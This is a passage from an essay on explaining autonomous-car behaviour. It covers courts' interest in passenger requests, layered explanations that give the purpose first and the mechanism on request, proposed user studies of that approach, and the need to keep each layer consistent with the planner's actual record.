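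Courts may also need to know what the passenger asked for, a kind of purpose that these rules do not emphasise. One of Deng and He's interviewees worried that he might be held responsible for a crash because the car had followed his instructions. Another preferred not to have a speed setting, since a passenger who chose to go faster might be blamed if the car then failed to react in time. If cars offer a fast style, as Braoui and colleagues' simulated car does, a court will want to know which style was active and whether it affected the car's behaviour. A record of the request would show which style was active, but engineers would have to rerun the scene with the other style to find out whether it affected what the car did.

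### Giving the purpose first and the mechanism on request

If different people need different explanations, a car could store all the information and show each person a suitable part. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) calls this a layered explanation. It proposes a single "explanation object" containing everything that the various audiences need, which software can unpack for each of them. For example, a taxi that has stopped for an ambulance might offer:

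1. "Stopping to let an ambulance pass. We should move in about a minute."
2. "The car detected a siren and flashing lights behind it."
3. A record of the detections, the predicted paths and the scores of each path the planner considered.

The passenger would hear the first layer and could ask for the second. Engineers and investigators could download the third. This would spare passengers detail they can't use. The 2018 proposal warns that detailed explanations can overwhelm people and that more information doesn't necessarily improve their performance. It also recommends telling users when an explanation is only an approximation produced afterwards.

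There is little evidence that layered explanations, which give the purpose first and the mechanism on request, work in cars. CEMA can follow a purpose with a cause when the passenger asks again, but its user study tested separate written explanations, not the conversation. In the simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, the steadiest drivers were those who heard both what the car was doing and why, but they heard both at once. To test layering, researchers could give some passengers only the purpose, others the purpose and mechanism together, and the rest the purpose with the mechanism on request. They could then compare how well each group predicted the car's behaviour and count how many people in the last group asked for the mechanism.

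Such a test should include stops in which the emergency system overrules the planner. "Stopping to avoid a cyclist" would be an acceptable first layer of explanation for a passenger who has no controls. A safety driver who heard only that would miss the warning in the next layer that the planner had failed, and would have no reason to ask for more because the first layer would seem complete. Safety drivers therefore need to hear the mechanism first whenever the planner has failed.

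The layers also have to come from the same record. If a language model writes the first layer from the traffic scene while the third layer gives the planner's scores, the two may disagree, and a passenger who reads only the first won't know. A company could check for this by comparing the purpose in each message with the reward component or software rule that determined the action. This would be straightforward for a planner with written scores. A network that imitates human drivers may have no such component or rule, in which case the first layer should state only what the car has detected and what it will do next.
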